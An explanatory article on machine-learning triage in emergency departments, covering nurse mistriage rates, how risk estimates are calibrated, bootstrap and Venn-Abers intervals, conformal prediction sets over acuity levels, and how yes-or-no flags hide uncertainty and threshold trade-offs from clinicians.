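# Risk intervals, yes-or-no flags and clinicians' trust in machine-learning triage

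## Triage models and what well-placed trust in them means

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does this soon after the patient arrives; on an emergency telephone line, a dispatcher does it without seeing the patient. A triage model is a computer program that uses patterns machine-learning methods have found in earlier patients' records to estimate a patient's urgency or risk from what staff know at or soon after first contact. Its output normally appears on a screen, and a nurse, physician or dispatcher decides whether to follow it. The model's benefit therefore depends on that decision as well as on the model's accuracy. The decision may in turn depend on whether the screen shows a bare warning, a recommended level of urgency, a percentage, a range or no answer.

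### Acuity levels and how often nurses get them right

The triage nurse quickly assigns each patient an acuity level, the urgency category that largely determines who is seen first. The nurse has little information to go on, only the patient's complaint, age, appearance and vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale developed by the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, in which 1 is the most urgent. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, nurses using the ESI first assess whether the patient is stable or likely to deteriorate and then, for stable patients only, how much the department will have to do.

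Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, divide the procedure into four decision points. The nurse assigns level 1 to a patient who needs a life-saving intervention immediately, and level 2 to any other patient who cannot safely wait. For the remaining patients, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource each will use, such as laboratory tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids. Patients who need none are level 5, and those who need one are level 4. If a patient needs two or more, the nurse checks the vital signs, then assigns level 3 if they are normal and must consider level 2 if they are abnormal.

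Patients in levels 1 and 2 are evaluated first, patients in levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, and patients in level 3 typically wait longer (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*). Other countries have their own scales, and levels on different scales are not equivalent. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, cites a comparison in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% on the ESI, 6.3% on the Manchester Triage System and 12.4% on the Netherlands Triage Standard.

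Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Measuring either requires a standard for how urgent the patient really was. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, based theirs on what happened after triage. Emergency physicians and nurses on the team listed the treatments that mark a critical illness, and an algorithm searched the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. If a patient in level 3 went on to need a ventilator, the visit counted as under-triage. If a patient in level 2 or 3 used fewer than two kinds of resource, it counted as over-triage. By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, for a total of 32.2% mistriaged.

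This standard is severe because it assumes the nurse could have known every test and treatment to come. Some of these errors were unavoidable at the triage desk for any nurse or model. The figures also apply to version 4 of the scale, and Sax and colleagues warn against extending their results to version 5, which appeared in 2023.

Anyone who evaluates a triage method, human or machine, needs three further measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the method picks out. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value starts from the other end: of the patients whom the method picks out, it is the share who really have the condition. Take "needs critical treatment" as the condition and "the nurse chose level 1 or 2" as the method. Sax and colleagues report a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity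 of 83.4%. Together with their counts of patients at each level, those percentages imply that roughly 164,000 patients needed critical treatment. Nurses put about 108,000 of them in the top two levels, along with some 855,000 patients who did not need it. The positive predictive value is then about 11%. (The paper prints 3.3 for it, which does not agree with its own counts.)

A positive predictive value that low can occur even when judgement is good, because only about 3% of the patients had the condition. At that prevalence, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. In a department where 10% of patients needed critical treatment, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 31%. Prevalence affects triage models in the same way, and a nurse who sees mostly false alarms has some reason to stop heeding them.

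Under-triage can delay care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had one of three emergencies: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a major heart attack. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Among patients with brain bleeds, those under-triaged waited 33.3 minutes longer than those correctly triaged for an order for blood-pressure medicine, and 2.4 minutes longer for an order for a head scan. Among patients with aortic tears, the extra waits were 17.6 minutes for the medicine order and 8.9 minutes for the scan order, and under-triaged patients spent about an hour longer in the department. For heart attacks, the differences were under a minute. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for obtaining an electrocardiogram very fast, and Sax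 and colleagues think this makes up for a wrong triage level. The comparison is observational, and it is uncertain how much early blood-pressure treatment helps patients with brain bleeds.

The harm from over-triage is less visible. It takes up beds and staff that sicker patients may need and adds to crowding. Reducing either error tends to increase the other. A nurse who put every patient in level 1 would never under-triage anyone, but staff could no longer use the levels to decide whom to see first.

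### What goes into a triage model and what comes out

Levin and colleagues, some of them employees of the diagnostics company Danaher, describe a triage system that ran in three US emergency departments. It uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems, which staff already record at triage. From these it computes three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. Fixed cut-offs then turn the probabilities into a recommended triage level. A high enough probability of either of the first two outcomes leads to level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the level and a plain-language explanation of the facts behind it, and is free to enter a different level.

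Other models learn to predict the triage level itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (2026) does this for the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, with data from 133,198 patients. The choice of target affects what counts as a correct prediction. A model fitted to nurses' levels learns their bad habits as well as their judgement. In the Californian data, for example, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other differences. A model fitted to outcomes avoids this problem but has another, because admission to intensive care depends on local practice and free beds as well as on how ill the patient is.

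A triage model can show a nurse the same calculation in several forms. Suppose it estimates a patient's risk of needing intensive care at 12%.

| Form of output | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | "High risk" |
| Recommended level | "Level 2" |
| Risk estimate | "12% risk of intensive care" |
| Risk estimate with interval | "12% risk of intensive care (range 5% to 26%)" |
| No answer | "No prediction: too few similar patients in the training data" |

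The flag appears because 12% is above a decision threshold that someone chose, perhaps 10%. A recommended level comes from several such thresholds. The bare percentage is credible only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 12 of every 100 patients given an estimate of 12% go to intensive care. The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is for this one patient. In the last row the model abstains, which means it gives no prediction because the uncertainty is too high or the patient is unlike those in its training data.

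### What models could do at triage by 2026

The most prominent result of 2026 comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026, *Science*), which compared o1, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, with two experienced physicians on 76 real emergency cases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Working from the written records, the model and the physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points: triage, the first encounter with a physician, and admission. Two other physicians graded the lists and could seldom tell which ones came from a machine. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. It named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases at that point, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. At admission the figures were 81.6%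 for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

The triage figures correspond to 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the physicians, so the model's lead is nine to thirteen patients at one hospital. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The model and the physicians worked from text, without seeing the patient, hearing the patient's breathing or viewing the images that staff use at the bedside. The experiment also tested diagnosis, not the assignment of acuity levels. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept because emergency decisions often depend on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient.

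The paper also doesn't analyse where or for whom the model fails, which matters more for trust. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed this out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a round-up of comments for journalists. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases. A nurse who knows only that the model is right about two times in three can't tell which patients it gets wrong.

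OpenAI has since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. Better performance would mean fewer errors, but it would not show anyone which outputs are wrong. Researchers are also testing language models on assigning the acuity level itself. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, consider them promising but prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact. To address this, they give the model triage guidelines and real past cases while it works.

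### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Trust is an attitude. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty because of what one expects of the system. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the clinician does after seeing the output. A clinician's reliance may not match their trust. A nurse may say they doubt the software and still accept its triage level forty times on a busy night, while a colleague who speaks warmly of it may change every second recommendation.

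For any one patient the model's recommendation is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or departs from it.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician departs |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Good advice used | Good advice wasted (under-reliance) |
| Model wrong | Error passed on to the patient (over-reliance) | Error caught |

Appropriate reliance means staying in the top left and bottom right cells. Even the bottom right does not guarantee a good result, because a nurse who rejects a wrong level 4 may choose level 5 for a patient who belongs in level 2. Not every case in the bottom left cell shows automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. A nurse who accepts a wrong level for a patient who is visibly grey and sweating shows the bias, but one who accepts it when nothing about the patient contradicts it has been unlucky.

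An average trust score cannot separate these cells. Suppose a model recommends the right level for 80 of 100 patients, and two nurses each follow it 80 times. The first follows all 80 right recommendations and rejects all 20 wrong ones. The second follows 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, which is 80% of each, as if choosing at random. Both might circle "4 out of 5" on a questionnaire about trust, and both agree with the model equally often. Yet the first nurse could place all 100 patients correctly, and the second at most 68, fewer than the 80 that the model's recommendations alone would place correctly. Telling the nurses apart requires two rates, how often each follows the model when it is right and how often when it is wrong. The more accurate the model, the more its right recommendations dominate any average, and the easier it is to overlook a nurse who accepts everything.

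Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 used measures that link trust to whether the system was correct; some used more than one method. Trust or willingness to use the system rose in 28 of the 57, but the reviewers caution that such a rise is not evidence of well-calibrated reliance.

Self-reported confidence is a weak guide to accuracy even when no machine is involved. In a 2015 study by Jordi and colleagues, 69 Swiss triage nurses rated 30 written cases with the ESI. They chose the correct level 59.6% of the time overall and only 42.8% of the time for the most urgent cases, yet 78% of them felt confident or very confident in their ratings. The nurses' confidence did not match their performance on these cases, although written cases are an imperfect test of bedside skill, and under-triage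 was far less common in the later Californian records than in this exercise, where the rate was 26.8%.

Average scores for clinicians working with a model are just as hard to interpret. The *Science* paper reprints results from older studies of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. On five cases about managing patients, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 42%, physicians with access to it 41%, and physicians without it 34%. Xing takes this as a hint that doctors defer to the model. On six diagnostic cases, however, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians with access 76%, and physicians without it 74%, which looks more like physicians failing to use good advice. The medians cannot confirm either interpretation because they do not show what any physician did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

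Filling in the four cells requires knowing whether the model was right about each patient. In an experiment, researchers can ensure this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations with right ones. In a working department, staff find out later, if at all, and the clinician's own action can obscure the answer. For example, a patient whom the nurse moves up to level 2 on the model's advice may get treatment early enough never to need intensive care, and the record will then look like over-triage.

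## How a risk estimate and the interval around it are made

A patient either goes to intensive care or doesn't, so staff can check a 12% risk estimate only across many patients. The range around an estimate is even harder to check, and the methods that produce ranges come with different guarantees.

### Calibration and how to check it

Write r for a patient's risk estimate and Y for the outcome, where Y = 1 means that the patient went to intensive care and Y = 0 means that the patient did not. A model is calibrated if, for every value p among its estimates,

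P(Y = 1 | r = p) = p.

The left side is the share of patients with estimate p who had the outcome. Suppose a hospital tries out a triage model on 6,525 patients and, to keep the arithmetic short, that the model produces only three different estimates.

| Risk estimate | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,950 | 99 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 12% | 1,175 | 141 | 75 | 6.4% |
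| 40% | 400 | 160 | 100 | 25.0% |
| All | 6,525 | 400 | 225 | 3.4% |

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the risk estimate. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, but here they all lie below it. Real models produce thousands of different estimates, so analysts draw a smooth curve and put a confidence band around it.

Two numbers usually summarise the curve. Analysts convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take logarithms, and fit the line

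log-odds of Y = a + b × log-odds of r.

The slope b is 1 when the estimates are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This often happens when a model fits the quirks of a small training set. With the slope held at 1, the intercept a is zero when the estimates are right overall and negative when they are too high overall. In the table, the observed odds are half the predicted odds in every row, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is ln(½), or −0.69.

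The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate r and the outcome Y, (1/n) Σ (r − Y)², and lower is better. This model scores 0.0319. Giving every patient the overall frequency of 3.4% would score 0.0333, and halving the model's odds, which corrects it completely, would lower its score to 0.0298. The uncorrected model predicts 400 admissions where 225 occur, but the scores differ little because the outcome is rare.

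Another common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins of estimates, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. Here it is 0.027. A model that gave every patient an estimate of 3.4% would have an error of zero but be useless for triage, so this measure is of little use without another that shows how well the model separates patients.

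The usual measure of separation is the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve (AUC). Each patient who went to intensive care is paired with each patient who did not, and the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the patient who went to intensive care had the higher estimate, with ties counting half. For the invented hospital it is 0.81. Halving everyone's odds leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so the c-statistic is the same before and after the correction and cannot reveal this kind of miscalibration. But the miscalibration can have a large effect when a threshold determines which patients are flagged. At a threshold of 10%, the uncorrected model flags 1,575 patients, compared with 400 after the correction.

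### Why calibration changes between hospitals and over time

The model in the table may have been perfectly calibrated where its developers built it but be poorly calibrated at a new hospital. If the new hospital has fewer intensive-care beds, patients with the same vital signs go to intensive care less often, and the model's estimates are all too high. The patients may also differ in ways the model has no data on, such as how long they wait before seeking help. Within one hospital, a new treatment or admission policy can also make the model less well calibrated from one year to the next.

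The best evidence for this comes from outside triage. A 2019 study of cardiovascular risk in English primary care, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, compared models that differed in their predictors, how they handled missing data, and whether they allowed for geography and the trend in disease over time. When the results were extrapolated to England, the choice of model could change whether 3.8 million patients appeared to need a statin, mostly depending on whether the model allowed for the time trend. Conventional population-wide performance measures did not detect these differences.

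*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer. Among patients with a predicted recurrence risk of 20%, the confidence band for the actual frequency in new data ran from about 25% to 45%. The discrepancy could be due to chance, or the new population may differ in its mix of patients or in how strongly each predictor is related to recurrence.

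Developers can correct the miscalibration by recalibrating the model on recent local data. For the invented hospital, subtracting 0.69 from every log-odds is enough. If the slope has also changed, or only some groups of patients are affected, a single shift won't be enough, and the developers may have to refit the model.

### Whether language models state calibrated confidence

A language model can give a percentage when asked how sure it is. The model generates that percentage as text, and testing is needed to show whether it matches how often the model is right.

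*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test in triage. It used 135 decision points from 62 cases in which a patient seeks advice, so the setting is closer to a symptom checker than to a triage desk. Five models assigned probabilities to four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. Four were general-purpose language models, and the fifth, Jev, is a commercial model trained to output probabilities. The calibration error, which here compares each model's confidence in its top choice with how often that choice was right, ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A baseline that gave the same four probabilities every time had an error of 0.009.

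That baseline is the 3.4% model again, and it shows why calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT Sol came first and Jev fourth on a measure of choosing the right action, but Jev had the best Brier score, at 0.610. Giving all four actions equal probability would score 0.750. All five models were weak at recognising that they lacked information. Of the 37 points where the right action was to ask for more, GPT Sol identified ten, Jev three and Gemini none. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient, it identified 36 of the 37, but it also rated the information insufficient at 54 of the 98 points where no more was needed. The study was exploratory, and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or minimised, which may have worsened their results.

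In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built simulated triage conversations from real emergency department records and had 11 language models score each ESI acuity level. They then looked at severe under-triage, where a model chose level 4 or 5 for a patient whom staff had recorded as level 1 or 2. Most models with enough such errors to judge were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two newest commercial models in the comparison, were less confident when they made these errors. That is encouraging because a hospital could use a drop in confidence to prompt a second look. But the study compared average confidence, and a model can be less confident when it is wrong and still be far too confident.

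*Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (2025) found that calibration differed by triage class, which a single calibration figure for a whole model would have hidden. Predictions of class 1 were overconfident, and those of class 4 came closest to the observed frequencies.

Confidence seems hardest to calibrate when information is missing, as it normally is at triage. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five older models 500 medical examination questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly with an average stated confidence of 80.9%, which is close to calibrated. The team then replaced the correct option in every question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, yet its average confidence was still 69.1%. When the team instead added warnings to the original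 questions that details might be missing, no model's confidence changed much. Examination questions differ from real patients, and removing an answer is an artificial way to remove information, but the result is a reason to distrust good calibration measured only on complete cases.

Recalibration can help language models too. *ConfTriage* (2026), a system that sorts lung nodules by their risk of cancer, fitted a logistic curve to a language model's stated confidence (Platt scaling). The calibration error halved, from 0.0845 to 0.0421, while the Brier score barely moved, from 0.1239 to 0.1230. The confidence scores matched actual outcomes more closely, but the model didn't get much better at telling nodules apart. A hospital needs cases with known outcomes to do this, and it would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

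### Uncertainty about the case and uncertainty about the estimate

Suppose two 70-year-olds arrive with the same chest pain and the same vital signs, and one goes to intensive care while the other goes home. A model that receives only those facts cannot distinguish between them, no matter how many earlier patients it was trained on. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and the risk estimate itself expresses it. An estimate of 12% means that intensive care is possible but unlikely. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether 12% is the right number. It is large when the training data include few similar patients, and more data reduce it.

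*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model's eight predictors explained 21% of the variation in who died, and the paper classes the remaining 79% as aleatoric and irreducible. The 79% is irreducible only with those eight predictors, because a ninth, such as a blood test, might explain some of it.

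The risk intervals discussed here express only epistemic uncertainty. An estimate of 50% with an interval of 49% to 51% means that the developers know the risk very precisely, but the patient is still about as likely to have the outcome as not.

### Refitting the model on bootstrap samples

The most widely usable way to get an interval is to simulate how a patient's risk estimate would vary if the developers had collected different patients to build the model. From the n patients in the training data, the developers draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing, so some patients appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. They repeat the whole process of building the model on this sample, including the choice of predictors and any tuning, and use the new model to estimate the risk of every original patient. They do all of this at least 200 times, with a new sample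 each time. For each patient, cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting estimates leaves a 95% interval.

Riley and colleagues did this in 2023 for the heart-attack model, once with all the available patients and once with a random 500 of them.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 2,851 | 35 |
| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Shift in one patient's estimate, average | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
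| Shift in one patient's estimate, largest | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Alternative estimates for a patient at 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

The small model is close to useless for the patient with an estimated risk of 20%, even though its c-statistic is slightly better. The c-statistic stayed mostly between 0.77 and 0.82 even across the bootstrap models, because it averages over all patients while individual patients' estimated risks move up and down.

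The same refitted models show how often a decision would change. At a threshold of 10%, some patients whose original estimated risk was 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another version of the small model. Riley and colleagues call this chance the classification instability index.

Bootstrapping can also change the risk estimate itself. In a prostate cancer example from the 2025 paper by Riley and colleagues, the fitted equation gave a man a risk of 5.1%, just above the 5% threshold at which he would choose a biopsy. The average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%, below the threshold. Riley and colleagues regard the average as the better estimate because it accounts for the equation's uncertainty.

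The method works with any kind of model, but refitting a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of time and computing power. Developers can also try to make the estimates themselves steadier. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) builds a stability requirement into training. In one of its datasets, the share of patients whose estimate differed significantly from the middle of their bootstrap estimates fell from 57.7% to 40.2%. An ensemble, which averages many models, was even steadier.

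A bootstrap interval shows how much a risk estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the training data, assuming that new patients come from the same population. It has no exact coverage guarantee. If the training hospital differs from the one using the model, all the refitted models share the same error, and the interval can be narrow yet miss the true risk.

### Venn-Abers predictors: a lower and an upper probability

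A Venn-Abers predictor adjusts the output of a finished model without changing the model itself. It needs a calibration set of patients with known outcomes whom the developers kept out of training. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts these patients by the model's score and fits a step function that never decreases. Each patient is assigned the observed frequency of the outcome among all patients on the same step.

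The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the program fits the staircase twice, once for each possible outcome. It first adds the patient to the calibration set as someone who did not go to intensive care, and takes the height of the patient's step as the lower probability, p₀. It then changes the patient's outcome to admitted to intensive care, fits the staircase again, and takes the new height as the upper probability, p₁.

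Suppose the patient is on a step with nine calibration patients, one of whom went to intensive care, and the refitting leaves the steps otherwise unchanged. Then p₀ = 1/10 and p₁ = 2/10, so the interval is 10% to 20%. If the step had 99 calibration patients, 11 of whom went to intensive care, the interval would be 11% to 12%. The observed frequency is one in nine in both cases, but the second interval is narrower because more calibration patients had similar scores.

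Some systems merge the two numbers into one. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a common formula, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which produces 18.2% for the wide interval. A different formula in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) produces 18.5%. Both formulas pull the result towards 50%, so at low risks a patient with few similar past patients gets a higher merged figure than one with many. A nurse who sees only that figure can't tell why it is higher.

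The original paper, *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), proves that the method's predictions are calibrated if patients are independent draws from one population. A later textbook treatment, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), describes the result as an interval that contains a calibrated prediction. That prediction is p₁ for patients who turn out to have the outcome and p₀ for those who don't, so nobody knows at triage which of the two it is. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* goes too far in claiming that, under the same assumption, the interval is certain to contain the true probability.

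Suppose half the patients with a certain score have a true risk of 2% and the other half have a true risk of 22%. With a large calibration set, the interval will narrow around 12%, which is perfectly calibrated for the group but excludes every patient's true risk. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) confirms that in finite samples calibration is guaranteed only on average, and that calibration at each value of the score is achieved only as the calibration set grows.

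A practical weakness of the method is that it uses only the score, so two patients with the same score get the same interval even if one is a common type of patient and the other is a very rare type. Bootstrap intervals can differ between these two patients.

### Prediction sets over acuity levels

When a model outputs an acuity level, conformal prediction can replace the single level with a set of levels. Suppose the model gives each patient a probability for each of the five ESI levels, and the developers want sets that contain the true level 90% of the time. They set the permitted error rate, α, to 0.1 and proceed as follows.

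1. They take n calibration patients whose true levels they know, and compute for each the score s = 1 − (the model's probability for the true level). A high score means that the model gave the truth little weight.
2. They sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cut-off q.
3. For a new patient, the set contains every level whose probability is at least 1 − q.

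With 99 calibration patients, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, meaning the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, a level needs a probability of at least 28% to enter the set.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 3% | 38% | 46% | 11% | 2% | {2, 3} |
| Second patient | 1% | 6% | 85% | 7% | 1% | {3} |

A system that showed only the likeliest level would display "level 3" for both.

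The procedure works because of a fact about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and so has a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th. It follows that

P(true level is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This method doesn't require a good model or calibrated probabilities. A poor model produces larger sets, and a set of all five levels is useless even though it always contains the correct one.

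The main limitation is that the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 800 are straightforward and their sets contain the true level 95% of the time, while the sets for the 200 hardest patients contain it only 70% of the time. In total, 760 + 140 = 900 sets contain the true level, which meets the 90% guarantee even though 30% of the hardest patients have sets that miss it. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with only 99 patients in its calibration set could easily end up with coverage of 85% or 95%.

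*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for drug doses in Parkinson's disease, where the conformal output is a range of doses. One remedy is to calibrate separately within groups, for example by age or by how uncertain the model is, which gives each group its own guarantee. But each group then has fewer calibration patients, so its cut-off is less reliable. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues instead use the width of a Venn-Abers interval to widen or narrow each patient's range. On records of 631 hospital admissions, their method kept the intended 80% coverage overall, and the ranges for the patients with the least uncertainty were 38.9% shorter than with standard methods. It does not give each group its own guarantee, because it calibrates everyone together.

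In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied conformal prediction to patients' risk of dying from sepsis. Some systems use the size of the prediction set to decide when to withhold an answer.

Calibrating on the levels that nurses entered carries over their mistakes, just as fitting a model to those levels does. The prediction set then includes the level the nurse entered, right or wrong, 90% of the time. Covering patients' true urgency at that rate requires calibration data that experts have reviewed.

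### Checking an interval when nobody knows the true risk

A hospital can check the coverage of prediction sets by comparing them with the levels that experts assign afterwards. It can't check risk intervals this way, because a patient's record eventually contains only a yes or no for intensive care, not a true risk such as 12%. Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, note that in general only a simulation, in which the researcher sets the true risks, can show how often such intervals contain them. A calibration curve with its confidence band is a partial substitute, because it concerns the average risk of everyone with a given estimate.

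Li and Engelhard propose to measure whether the intervals put patients in the right order, which can be checked against outcomes. As with the c-statistic, they pair each patient who had the outcome with each who did not. A pair is confidently correct if the whole interval of the patient who had the outcome lies above the other patient's, confidently incorrect if it lies wholly below, and ambiguous if the two overlap. The share of confidently correct pairs is a lower AUC, and one minus the share of confidently incorrect pairs is an upper AUC.

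They tried this on a standard diabetes dataset, fitting one type of model and making 90% intervals for it in two ways.

| Intervals from | Ordinary AUC | Confidently correct | Ambiguous | Confidently incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.830 | 26.5% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.831 | 67.5% | 24.9% | 7.6% |

The deep ensemble, a set of separately trained versions of the model, gave intervals that settled far more pairs, but it was also confidently wrong about roughly eleven times as many. Both sets of intervals are labelled "90%", and their ordinary AUCs are practically equal, so a hospital that compared vendors on AUC would see no difference between them.

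Li and Engelhard tested the measure on predictions of death in hospital, made from the first 24 hours of data in a large set of US records. They allowed at most 10% of pairs to be confidently incorrect, then looked for the model with the most confidently correct pairs. This favoured a random forest, with 63.7%, over the model with the highest ordinary AUC. Logistic regression exceeded the limit, with 15.2% of pairs confidently incorrect. The measure is useful for comparing systems, but it can't validate an interval, since intervals can order patients well and still all be too high or too narrow.

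### The 12% patient

The patient in the earlier example had an estimated 12% risk of intensive care, in a department with a decision threshold of 10%. If the developers refitted the model on 1,000 bootstrap samples, the 1,000 estimates might still average 12%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 21%, and 300 of them might fall below 10%. A smaller training set could have produced a wider interval, such as the 5% to 26% in the earlier table of screen outputs.

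A system that uses only the estimate flags this patient. Li and Engelhard describe a stricter rule that raises the flag if the whole interval is above the threshold, leaves it down if the whole interval is below, and otherwise makes no call. Under that rule, this patient gets no call because the interval includes the threshold.

Which is better depends on what the nurse can do next. If she must decide at once without learning more, the interval changes little, since 12% is still the best single figure and it is above the threshold. In this case, critics of showing intervals reasonably object that a probability already expresses uncertainty and that a second layer is hard to explain. But a triage nurse can usually learn more by repeating the blood pressure or asking a physician to see the patient. An interval that straddles the threshold is a reason to do so, if clinicians read it that way.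 Riley and colleagues make a similar argument for showing the uncertainty, though they would not show it to every patient by default.

The same interval would matter much less if the threshold were 5%, which is below the whole interval, or 25%, which is above it. If the screen then labelled the estimate "uncertain" only because the interval was wide, the nurse would go looking for information that could hardly change the decision.

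More training data might narrow the interval to between 11% and 13%. The flag would then be unlikely to change, but about 88 of every 100 such patients would still not need intensive care.

All of this assumes that the model is calibrated in this department. If the department is the invented hospital in the calibration table, the patient's odds are half what the model gives. The estimate then falls to 6.4% and the interval to roughly 3% to 12%, so the patient should not have been flagged. The original interval of 6% to 21% does not reflect this error, because all 1,000 refitted models came from the same training data.

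## What a yes-or-no flag hides from the clinician

The system shows "High risk" whenever a patient's estimated risk reaches the decision threshold t. A nurse who sees only that flag beside the 12% patient's name can't tell that the estimate is just above t or that its interval extends below t.

If the threshold is 10%, patients with estimated risks of 11% and 85% get the same flag, while patients at 9% and 0.1% get no flag. Yet a slightly faster pulse might be all that separates the patient at 9% from the one at 11%. The flag also hides the width of the risk interval. Two patients with an estimate of 30% look the same on the screen, even if one has an interval of 27% to 33% and the other 6% to 65%. For the second patient, a model built from a different sample of past patients might well have raised no flag.

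### The harm ratio in a threshold

The nurse also can't see what trade-off the threshold makes between missed cases and false alarms. Let L be the harm done when a critically ill patient goes unflagged, and F the harm done when the system flags a patient who is not critically ill. F includes the nurse's time, the occupied bed and the longer wait for someone else. For a patient with risk p, leaving the flag down costs pL on average, and raising it costs (1 − p)F. The flag is worth raising when pL is greater than (1 − p)F. At the threshold the two are equal:

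tL = (1 − t)F, so L/F = (1 − t)/t.

| Decision threshold | One missed case counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 false alarms |
| 5% | 19 false alarms |
| 10% | 9 false alarms |
| 20% | 4 false alarms |
| 50% | 1 false alarm |

A hospital that sets the threshold at 10% is treating one missed case as nine times as bad as one false alarm. This is true even if nobody discussed the ratio and the committee just accepted the vendor's default or picked a number that kept the alarms bearable. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls the ratio an exchange rate and treats it as subjective, so it recommends judging a model over a range of reasonable rates. A nurse who thinks a missed case is thirty times as bad as a false alarm would want a flag at about 3%. If she doesn't know the threshold, she may be reassured when a patient with an 8% risk isn't flagged, though by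 her own standards she should be worried.

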